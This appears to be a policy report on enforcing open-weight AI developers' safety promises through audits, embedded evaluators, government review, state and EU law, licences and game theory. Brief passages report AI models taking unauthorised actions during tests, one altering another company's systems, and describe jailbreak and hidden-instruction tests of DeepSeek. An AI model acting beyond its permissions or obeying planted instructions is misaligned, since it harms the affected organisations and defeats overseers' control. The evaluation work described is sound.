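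Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before starting work, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from auditors, who know how to examine a company's management and records. An open-weight review needs both, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran its worst-case test on schedule but may not be able to tell whether the test was any good.

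Some new audit services retest a product regularly. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have paired an established security audit with technical tests repeated every quarter. This suits a hosted product, because its developer can fix any problems the tests find. If an open-weight model fails a test three months after release, the developer can only warn people and improve the next version.

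Outside testing can also cause harm. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, misconfigured an evaluation of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, and the model then reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in separate tests at UK AISI. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. Outside testers therefore need good security as well as independence, especially if they hold unreleased weights, which a thief could publish before the review ended.

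### The December 2026 deadlines

On 3 December 2026, the companies that signed the Joint Commitment met the Trump administration's AI task force and agreed dates for carrying it out. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, breaks it down into five commitments:

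- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates improve on September's text, which had none. Outsiders can check whether a company has met some of them, such as the date for announcing its plan. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring its auditor on 31 December and not receive the first report until two years later.

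None of the five commitments mentions open weights. They should still cover an open model to some extent, because the four layers of the Joint Commitment apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, with no exception for models whose weights will be public. If Meta trains such a model, its auditor should examine the controls on it. But the deadlines are not linked to any release, so Meta could meet them all and still publish the weights in mid-January, before its minimum standards were due or its auditor had examined anything.

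The five commitments also don't require the auditors to publish anything, or the companies to name their auditors. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditors report to the board committee. A customer or regulator may know that an audit took place but not what the auditor examined or found. Desai recommends that reports set out their scope, limitations and main findings clearly enough for regulators and customers to judge them, but the signatories have not committed to this.

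### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have much the same access to a company's systems and staff as its employees do. They can follow a model through its development, so they don't have to rely on what the company sends them near launch.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, calls on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators and lists the conditions that would make the evaluators' work credible. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that do such evaluations, so they were partly setting terms for their own field, but most of the terms restrict evaluators as well as companies.

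Two companies have since announced arrangements of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes the access the company gave to six METR staff, whom it likened to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop ways to examine how AI models work.

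| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and others | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
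| Publication | Evaluators control their reports and can release findings and evidence after redaction | Anthropic cannot veto the reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the Forum's minimum on all three points. Anthropic's other evaluators, however, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

How OpenAI's terms compare with the Forum's depends on the details. An agreed scope could be as wide as the Forum asks or leave out the systems that matter most. "Confidential" could cover more than the Forum's list, since a company might treat an embarrassing test score as confidential even if publishing it would endanger nobody. A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to agree.

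The effect of payment on an evaluator's independence is harder to judge from a contract. The Forum's signatories say evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on their findings, and should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. A fixed fee agreed in advance would meet the first requirement, but an evaluator might still soften a report to improve its chances of being hired again. The signatories therefore also want funding that continues after unwelcome findings. METR has avoided much of this problem. Its stated policy in 2025 was not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it used free computing credits from them.

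Of these terms, the one on delay matters most for an open-weight release. Suppose an evaluator finishes a critical report ten days before a company plans to publish a model's weights, and the company asks for three weeks to check it for confidential material. The public would read the report 11 days after the release. With a hosted model, customers could still press the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but with open weights the criticism would come too late. The company could avoid this by promising not to publish the weights until the report is out, so that asking for more time would delay its launch.

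Evaluators may be able to influence a release before then by going to the board, which would still make the decision. AI Evaluator Forum signatories want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with directors, so that managers cannot tone down a warning first.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed. Embedding evaluators would do more for open-weight safety at companies that publish very capable open models, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, because the evaluators would be looking for problems that nobody could fix after release.

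### Government testers and the unpublished US review

Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI don't depend on developers for money, and they may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking. But they usually need the developer's cooperation to see a model before its release, and neither has the power to block publication. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the weights were due, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

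The US government created a more formal review in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The shorter period leaves developers little time to act on the results. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that one purpose of the review is to let developers repair flaws before a model comes out. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. At that pace, a developer that submitted its model 30 days before release would have eight days for repairs, compared with 68 under the earlier draft.

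However, CAISI may not do the testing. The order assigns the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It gives CAISI no role, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, declined to answer questions about this, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter.

On 4 August, officials discussed the detailed rules with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration decided not to publish them, and The Information reported in early November that it was still refusing to release information about them. What outsiders know comes mostly from people familiar with the meetings. Nolan pieced together these features:

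- The review covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either condition.
- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch.
- Officials from several agencies run the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

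Some of these rules would suit open-weight models well. Testing a nearly finished version makes it less likely that the published weights will differ from those the government examined, and tight security reduces the chance of theft before the review ends. But because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether a company that agreed to the review withheld a model it should have submitted.

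The review is formally voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But developers have good reason to cooperate, because in the same month the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

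### Should the review cover open-weight models?

The US review appears to exclude open-weight models. The White House has not explained why, and Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some worried that exclusion would hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a developer's duty to reduce risks should not depend on its separate business decision to publish the weights. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark models. Version 1.1, which was closed, broke into another company's systems during testing. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from rigorous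 testing if version 1.1 needed it.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on 9 July and disclosed the break-in on 5 August, almost four weeks later. Because version 1.1 was closed, Meta could still change or withdraw it, an option it would not have had with version 1.2.

One of the three main arguments against including open models is that a review would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards after downloading the weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests this as a likely reason for the exclusion. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too, for instance through fine-tuning. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the developer of a closed model can often detect the misuse and stop it.

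A better reply is that the objection applies only to a review of safeguards. Officials could remove the model's refusals and test what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The results would still apply after someone stripped the safeguards, and officials would not have to trust the company's account of those safeguards. Removable safeguards therefore justify reviewing open models differently, and perhaps more strictly, but not exempting them.

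Another argument is that a ban on a model that failed review would be impossible to enforce. MacCarthy thinks a review must come with the power to ban dangerous models. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy responds that most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to find the model or a large cloud company to run it, and US law can reach both. A ban would still deter ordinary businesses and many users, as bans on other goods do.

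Both are partly right, because pressure on cloud companies works better against very large models than against small ones. The argument is mostly about models that are already public. If Meta submits a model before publishing its weights, officials can object while Meta still has the only copy.

Foreign models are much harder to review; Moonshot, for example, has little reason to hand an unreleased model to American national security officials. MacCarthy proposes that the US make safety review a condition of market access for every model, open or closed, foreign or American, and seek China's cooperation on narrow technical risks. That condition would give the US some influence over a company that sells hosted services to American businesses, but less over a developer that makes its money elsewhere and gives its weights away.

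The remaining argument for exclusion, which Tech Brew considers probably the bigger reason, is competitive. The administration wants American companies to publish more open models so that users have alternatives to cheap Chinese ones, and a month-long review might discourage companies from doing so. The review would burden a small developer more than Google, particularly if the developer's own staff had limited use of the model during that time. If a Chinese rival published a similar model while an American company waited, customers might choose the rival's.

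That is a good reason to make the review quick and publish its rules, but a poor reason to exempt a very capable model. A small company's model could be exempt if, in the areas that worry officials, it is clearly weaker than models already available. The government could also give the company computing power for the tests. Under the complete exclusion people have described, the most dangerous American open model could skip the review while a less dangerous closed model went through it.

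Governments can test an open model early without an agreement if its developer offers it through a hosted service before publishing the weights, since officials can use the service like any other customer. But they can't fully remove the model's safeguards or train it further unless the developer lets them, so their results may understate what people could do with the model once they download it.

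### Testing after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. A university in India can run the same files as a government laboratory in Washington, remove the model's refusals, and repeat a test until it understands the result. Tests of a closed model are harder to repeat because the developer can change the model between tests or close the tester's account.

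CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) is a good example of such a test. Using a common technique for getting past safeguards, CAISI got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material the models were working on as agents. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models.

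CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to beat Chinese ones, so a reader might reasonably suspect bias. Because the weights are open, DeepSeek or anyone else with suitable hardware can run a similar test and dispute CAISI's findings. But CAISI published its results four months after DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May. Companies could still use the findings to decide whether to build on the model, but people who wanted help with malicious requests could already have downloaded it.

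Tests after release can expose some false claims by developers. Thinking Machines said copies of Inkling with refusals removed gave no new help with weapons or hacking. A skilled team could make such a copy and test the claim. If the team found the copy was much better at hacking than comparable open models, the company would have to explain the difference.

Outsiders can't learn from the weights what threshold the company set, whether it changed the threshold after seeing a score, or what staff told the board. Researchers also may not have the developer's tests, since publishing detailed questions about biological weapons could be dangerous and would let developers train models on the answers. Many small research groups can't afford to run a very large model, so they can't repeat the work even with the weights.

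Only open weights let the public check whether an outside evaluator tested exactly the model that a company released. Before the release, the evaluator could publish a checksum of the files it tested. A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. After the release, anyone could compute the checksum of the download and compare the two. If they differed, the company would have to explain what had changed. For this to work, the evaluator would need the final files, including any compressed versions the company planned to publish, and enough time to test them before the launch.

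## Can a broken promise be enforced under existing law?

Existing law can sometimes punish a developer for breaking a safety promise, but it can rarely stop the release. Most relevant laws deal with lies, lost money or injuries, and courts usually hear such cases after the weights are public.

On 1 March, Tamarack, an invented American company, announces a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its blog post promises that two outside organisations will test the model and that it will spend 60 days on a monitored service before Tamarack publishes the weights. Tamarack publishes them on 11 March, after ten days and no outside tests. On 5 April a criminal group uses a modified copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because her doctors can't see her records.

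| Law | Who could sue Tamarack | Main obstacle | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Federal and state officials, sometimes customers | Tamarack can end the deception by announcing its new plan | Rarely |
| Securities | Federal officials, investors who bought or sold shares | Proving that Tamarack knew its statement was false | Very unlikely |
| Contract | Anyone whose agreement contains the promise | Most people have no such agreement | Yes, if that person acts in time |
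| Negligence | The patient, perhaps the hospital | Proving that the early release caused the injury | Almost never |
| California and New York AI laws | Each state's attorney general | The laws cover few open models | Not through their penalties |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The strict duties cover only the most capable models | Possibly |

### Deceptive statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

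Tamarack's post could meet that test. A business might well have chosen the model because outsiders were going to test it. If managers had already scheduled the release for 11 March, the post was false when it was published. If they changed their minds on 9 March because a rival had launched something similar, Tamarack would have a better defence, since the post had described its real plan at the time.

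The FTC has pursued broken promises before, especially about privacy. It accused Facebook of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private, and in 2012 it put the company under an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. For a first offence, the FTC often gets only an order about future conduct, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its main route into federal court to recover consumers' money.

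The FTC can also ask a court to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, but the violation would be misleading people, not publishing weights. Suppose Tamarack posts a notice on 9 March saying that it has dropped the tests and will release the model in two days. Nobody who reads the notice is misled any longer, so the FTC has little left to stop under consumer law, even if the release is reckless.

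Only the FTC can sue under the federal statute. State attorneys general can sue under state consumer laws, and customers often can too. In California, private plaintiffs generally need to have lost money or property, which someone who downloaded the model for free may have trouble showing.

### Statements to investors

Investors can sue a company that misled them about something important. Under the main federal rule on securities fraud, they must show that the statement was false, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares, and that the falsehood caused them a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case without proving that any investor relied on the statement or lost money.

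Tamarack's shareholders may have trouble showing a loss. Publishing early could have raised the share price by winning customers from the rival. If the price fell after the hospital attack, the shareholders would have to show how much of the fall was due to news that Tamarack had skipped its tests, rather than to other events that week.

Under securities law, courts usually treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead an investor, while a specific figure such as "60 days" is precise enough to be false. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are the least useful to everyone else.

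Listed companies also get some protection for statements about their plans if they add meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering. Tamarack could have written that it planned to wait 60 days but might release sooner if competitors did. Warnings also matter in an offering, because they make it harder for investors to claim they weren't told about a risk. Duball reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

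### Who received an enforceable promise?

A contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something. Tamarack's blog post asked for nothing in return, so someone who read and believed it has no contract. People who download the weights accept a licence, but a typical open licence supplies the model "as is" and doesn't mention how it was tested.

American courts can sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Suppose the hospital read the post and put off an expensive security upgrade until late April, then had to pay for emergency work in March. It could sue for the extra cost, but it would have to convince a judge that relying on a company's blog post was reasonable, and the money would not restore the missing 50 days.

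A customer with a written agreement is in a much better position. Suppose a bank paid for early access under a contract that bars Tamarack from publishing the weights before 30 April. If the bank hears about the new plan on 8 March, it can ask a court to block publication until the case is decided. Judges will consider whether money could repair the harm later. The bank can argue strongly that it couldn't, because nobody can recall published weights.

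Of the four general bodies of American law, contract is the most likely to stop a release in time. But the promise belongs to the bank, so Tamarack could offer the bank a discount to waive the clause, and the hospital would have no say. Who holds the promise therefore matters as much as its terms, because a bank wants a good price and would have more reason to sell its consent than a public body or a safety organisation.

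### Does a promise help to define reasonable care?

The injured patient could sue Tamarack for negligence. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused her injury.

A broken promise would help someone suing the developer, though less than one might expect. Courts often let a jury see a company's own safety rules as evidence of what it considered prudent. But the legal standard is what a reasonable developer would have done, even if this one promised more. If a developer's own promises set the standard, one with stricter rules than its competitors would face more liability than one with no rules.

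Under a related doctrine, people who take on a task that protects others can be liable for physical injuries if they do it carelessly and either their carelessness raises the danger or someone relied on them. The patient could argue that the hospital delayed its upgrade because it was counting on the 60 days. Her argument would be stronger if Tamarack had started the tests and run them carelessly, since courts are less willing to impose a duty on someone who promised to help and then did nothing.

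Tamarack would probably point out that most open-weight developers don't commission thorough outside tests either. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T. J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tugs didn't have them, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

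Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. If Tamarack had kept its promise, the criminals could not have had the weights on 5 April, which helps the patient's case. But they might have used another downloadable model on the same day if it was just as good at breaking into hospitals. Tamarack could also argue that strangers committed the crime. Courts often accept this defence when the crime was hard to foresee. Here the promise helps the patient, because a company that announces tests and a monitored period out of fear of misuse will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

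The hospital's own claim might be weaker than the patient's, because many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

People harmed by AI systems can also try suing under a law that prohibits what the model did. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI violated a California statute on unauthorised computer access. That claim doesn't depend on any safety promise. It would be harder to make against Tamarack, because OpenAI was running its own models, whereas criminals were running Tamarack's.

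### California and New York turn frameworks into duties

California and New York have laws that require some developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53.

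Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its risk thresholds, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model. Deploying a model means making it available to others for uses including "modification" and "copying", which clearly covers publishing weights.

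Suppose that Tamarack is large enough, that its model counts as a frontier model, and that it put both promises in its framework. Publishing after ten days without tests would then break the law, and either state's attorney general could seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. A company that only just meets the revenue test takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

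The duty to follow its framework wouldn't cover promises Tamarack made only in a blog post. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption would probably cover an honest plan that Tamarack later dropped.

Tamarack could also change its framework. Both laws give a developer 30 days to publish and explain a material change. Tamarack could delete the 60-day wait on 10 March, release the weights the next day, and publish the change on 9 April. An attorney general could argue that the published version still applied until then, but neither law is clear on this.

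The public would find out about the missing tests sooner. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so Tamarack would have to disclose that none did. But the report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it could come out at the same time as the weights.

Neither law requires a developer to promise a waiting period or to name a result that would stop a release. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text has no such ban. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they deploy a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details.

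Both laws are stricter than many companies' own policies about which information counts as already available. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Tamarack therefore couldn't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a rival's open model already gives the same instructions for making a weapon.

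### Who enforces the state laws?

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and RAISE creates no right for private people to sue. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. The attorney general has to depend on press reports, suspicions and tips from staff. SB 53 does protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a substantial danger to public safety.

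An employee's tip might let the state act before a release. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to halt unlawful business practices. If an employee learned on 5 March that nobody had booked the outside tests and reported it, the state might have a few days to seek such an order. The case would be novel, and the state would have to argue that Tamarack was about to break its framework even though Tamarack could still rewrite it.

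New York is setting up enforcement of its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate office in the state's financial regulator has opened registration and will oversee incident reports. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that this office made its first full-time hire only in September.

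*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that California still has basic questions to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. New York's text, unlike California's, calls for developers to describe their practices "in detail".

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits of large developers. A draft federal bill could override all three state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

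### Which open-weight developers do the state laws reach?

The computing threshold is very high for an open model. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of active weights (those the model uses for each piece of text) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from).

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or 3 × 10²⁴, operations, roughly 3% of the threshold. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 560 billion active weights to cross it. Later training counts too, so a developer that does a great deal of reinforcement learning could cross the threshold with a smaller model.

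| Developer | More than $500 million in revenue in 2025? | Are its open models above 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Varies by model; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was far below |
| Thinking Machines | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
| Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai | Probably not | Unclear for the newest; Kimi K2 was far below |

A company must follow a framework only if it passes both tests, and the framework needs to cover only its frontier models. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of its closed models, but neither law would cover another model the size of gpt-oss if OpenAI published one. Amazon's Ergo may also fall outside both laws, depending on how much computing power Amazon used to train it.

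A smaller company whose model crosses the computing threshold has some duties, such as publishing a basic report and not making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. Those penalties could soon apply to the companies in the last row, because the revenue test is based on the previous year. A company that earned $600 million in 2026 would meet it in 2027.

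RAISE does not exempt Chinese or French developers. It applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York, which probably includes any model that New Yorkers can download. But a penalty would be hard to collect from a company with no office or money in the United States.

California's legislators knew about part of this gap. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Open-weight models that are good at hacking may already have reached that point.

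### The EU's open-source exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of its paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

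The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold at about 56 billion active weights. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including adversarially, and reduce systemic risks, even if its weights are open.

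The Act doesn't enforce Tamarack's promise itself. It has no 60-day rule, and Tamarack could do everything its blog post promised and still violate the Act by testing badly. But if the model was above the threshold and Tamarack published it without a proper evaluation, the Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any sizeable company, that is a much larger potential penalty than California's $1 million.

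The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, only an early restriction would do much good. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may give officials time to ask questions before the release.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Major EU cases against technology companies have often taken more than a year, so the law's effect on releases since then may not be visible for some time. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the law.

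Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on the model, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

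The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

Some developers follow the Code without being sure that they have to. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss-made open model Apertus comes with Code of Practice documents that its developers publish voluntarily, without claiming to have met any legal duty.

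### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. A national standards committee issued the first two versions, in 2024 and 2025, as guidance that described risks and recommended precautions but set no penalties for ignoring them. Such guidance becomes binding when a law, regulation or mandatory standard adopts it.

If Tamarack were a Chinese company and released its weights 50 days early, it would therefore face little risk from the framework alone. But officials have a lot of informal influence over Chinese technology companies, and a firm that wants good relations with them may treat guidance as more than advice.

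China has also had binding rules on generative AI services since 2023. Özcan and colleagues found that they apply to both open and closed models but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules focus less on testing for dangerous abilities, which Tamarack failed to do.

### Licences bind users, not the developer

An open-weight licence sets conditions for the people who use a model. Nvidia's Open Model Agreement, for example, defines "You" as whoever exercises the permissions it grants. If Tamarack's licence bans hacking, the criminals who attacked the hospital broke it, and Tamarack could sue them if it could find them. The licence gives the hospital no claim against Tamarack for skipping its tests. Its "as is" clause may protect Tamarack from customers' claims, but it shouldn't affect any claim by the patient, who never agreed to it.

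Many licences set no limits on use that a user could break. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use.

Even where a licence has such rules, a developer may have trouble enforcing them. The rules usually rest on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. Businesses will probably comply anyway to avoid the legal risk, but a licence is unlikely to deter people who intend to commit crimes, because they already face more serious legal risks.

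The rules also tend to disappear as people modify and repost a model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, using October 2025 data. It traced 133,812 models back to 1,916 originals with ethical limits on use and checked whether the later versions still displayed any such limits.

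The share of models that displayed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps of modification. At that rate, about 35% of models would still display a restriction after two steps and 20% after three. The researchers also found that public documents were good enough to work out the restrictions on 26% of models six steps from the original and on only 9% at seven steps.

A missing notice doesn't cancel the original terms, which may still bind someone who has never seen them. The study measured what people could learn from public pages, and it relied on a software tool that made some classification errors. But a restriction that nobody can find is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, and a company that wants to comply may have no way to learn the terms.

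Careless copying seems to explain much of the loss of licence terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. Yet *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when the licence changed between versions, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's limits on use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model went into a software application, the application's licence omitted the model's restrictions in 35.5% of cases.

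Hosting platforms could slow this down. Xu and colleagues simulated two policies for Hugging Face. In the first, new versions inherited the licence of the model they came from. The platform had to enforce this rule almost perfectly to make much difference, because some chains start with a model that has no clear licence to inherit. The second policy required uploaders to declare a licence in those cases, which helped even with moderate enforcement.

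A gated download, such as the one for Apertus on Hugging Face, can record who agreed to the rules. But the record covers only people who download the model there, and anyone they give a copy to can use it without agreeing to anything.

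## Why would a developer keep a promise that costs it money?

Courts can rarely stop a release in time, so whether a developer finishes its review usually depends on its own interests. Waiting can cost it a lot if a rival launches first. Others can count on the promise only if the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

### Two developers and a review

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each promised to review a new open-weight model for three months before publishing it. If both wait, each earns $30 million. If only one waits, the other takes many of its customers and earns $40 million, while the one that waited earns $10 million. If both release early, neither gets a head start and both have to support a rushed product, so each earns $20 million.

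| | Birch waits | Birch releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| **Alder releases early** | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

Alder doesn't know what Birch will do, but it earns 1 more by releasing early either way. If Birch waits, Alder earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If Birch releases early, Alder earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. Birch faces the same figures, so both release early and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both companies meant their promises when they made them.

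A penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a big customer, can change the result. If releasing early costs a company more than 1 on average, waiting is the better choice whatever the other company does. That average depends on the chance of being caught. If outsiders detect only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, because a one-in-four chance of losing 4 costs 1 on average. In this example, 4 is $40 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. If outsiders detected every breach, any penalty over $10 million would be enough, so improving detection can deter breaches as much as quadrupling the penalty.

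Alder and Birch will release other models later, so each can also punish the other for breaking its promise. Suppose each keeps its promise to wait until the other breaks theirs, then releases all its later models early. Let *d* be the value now of earning 1 in the next round. If *d* is 0.8, earning 10 next round is worth as much as earning 8 now.

- Keeping the promise every time is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *d*).
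- Breaking it now is worth 4 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, which equals 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or *d* ≥ ½. A company that breaks its promise gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so it will keep the promise if the next round is worth at least half as much to it as this one.

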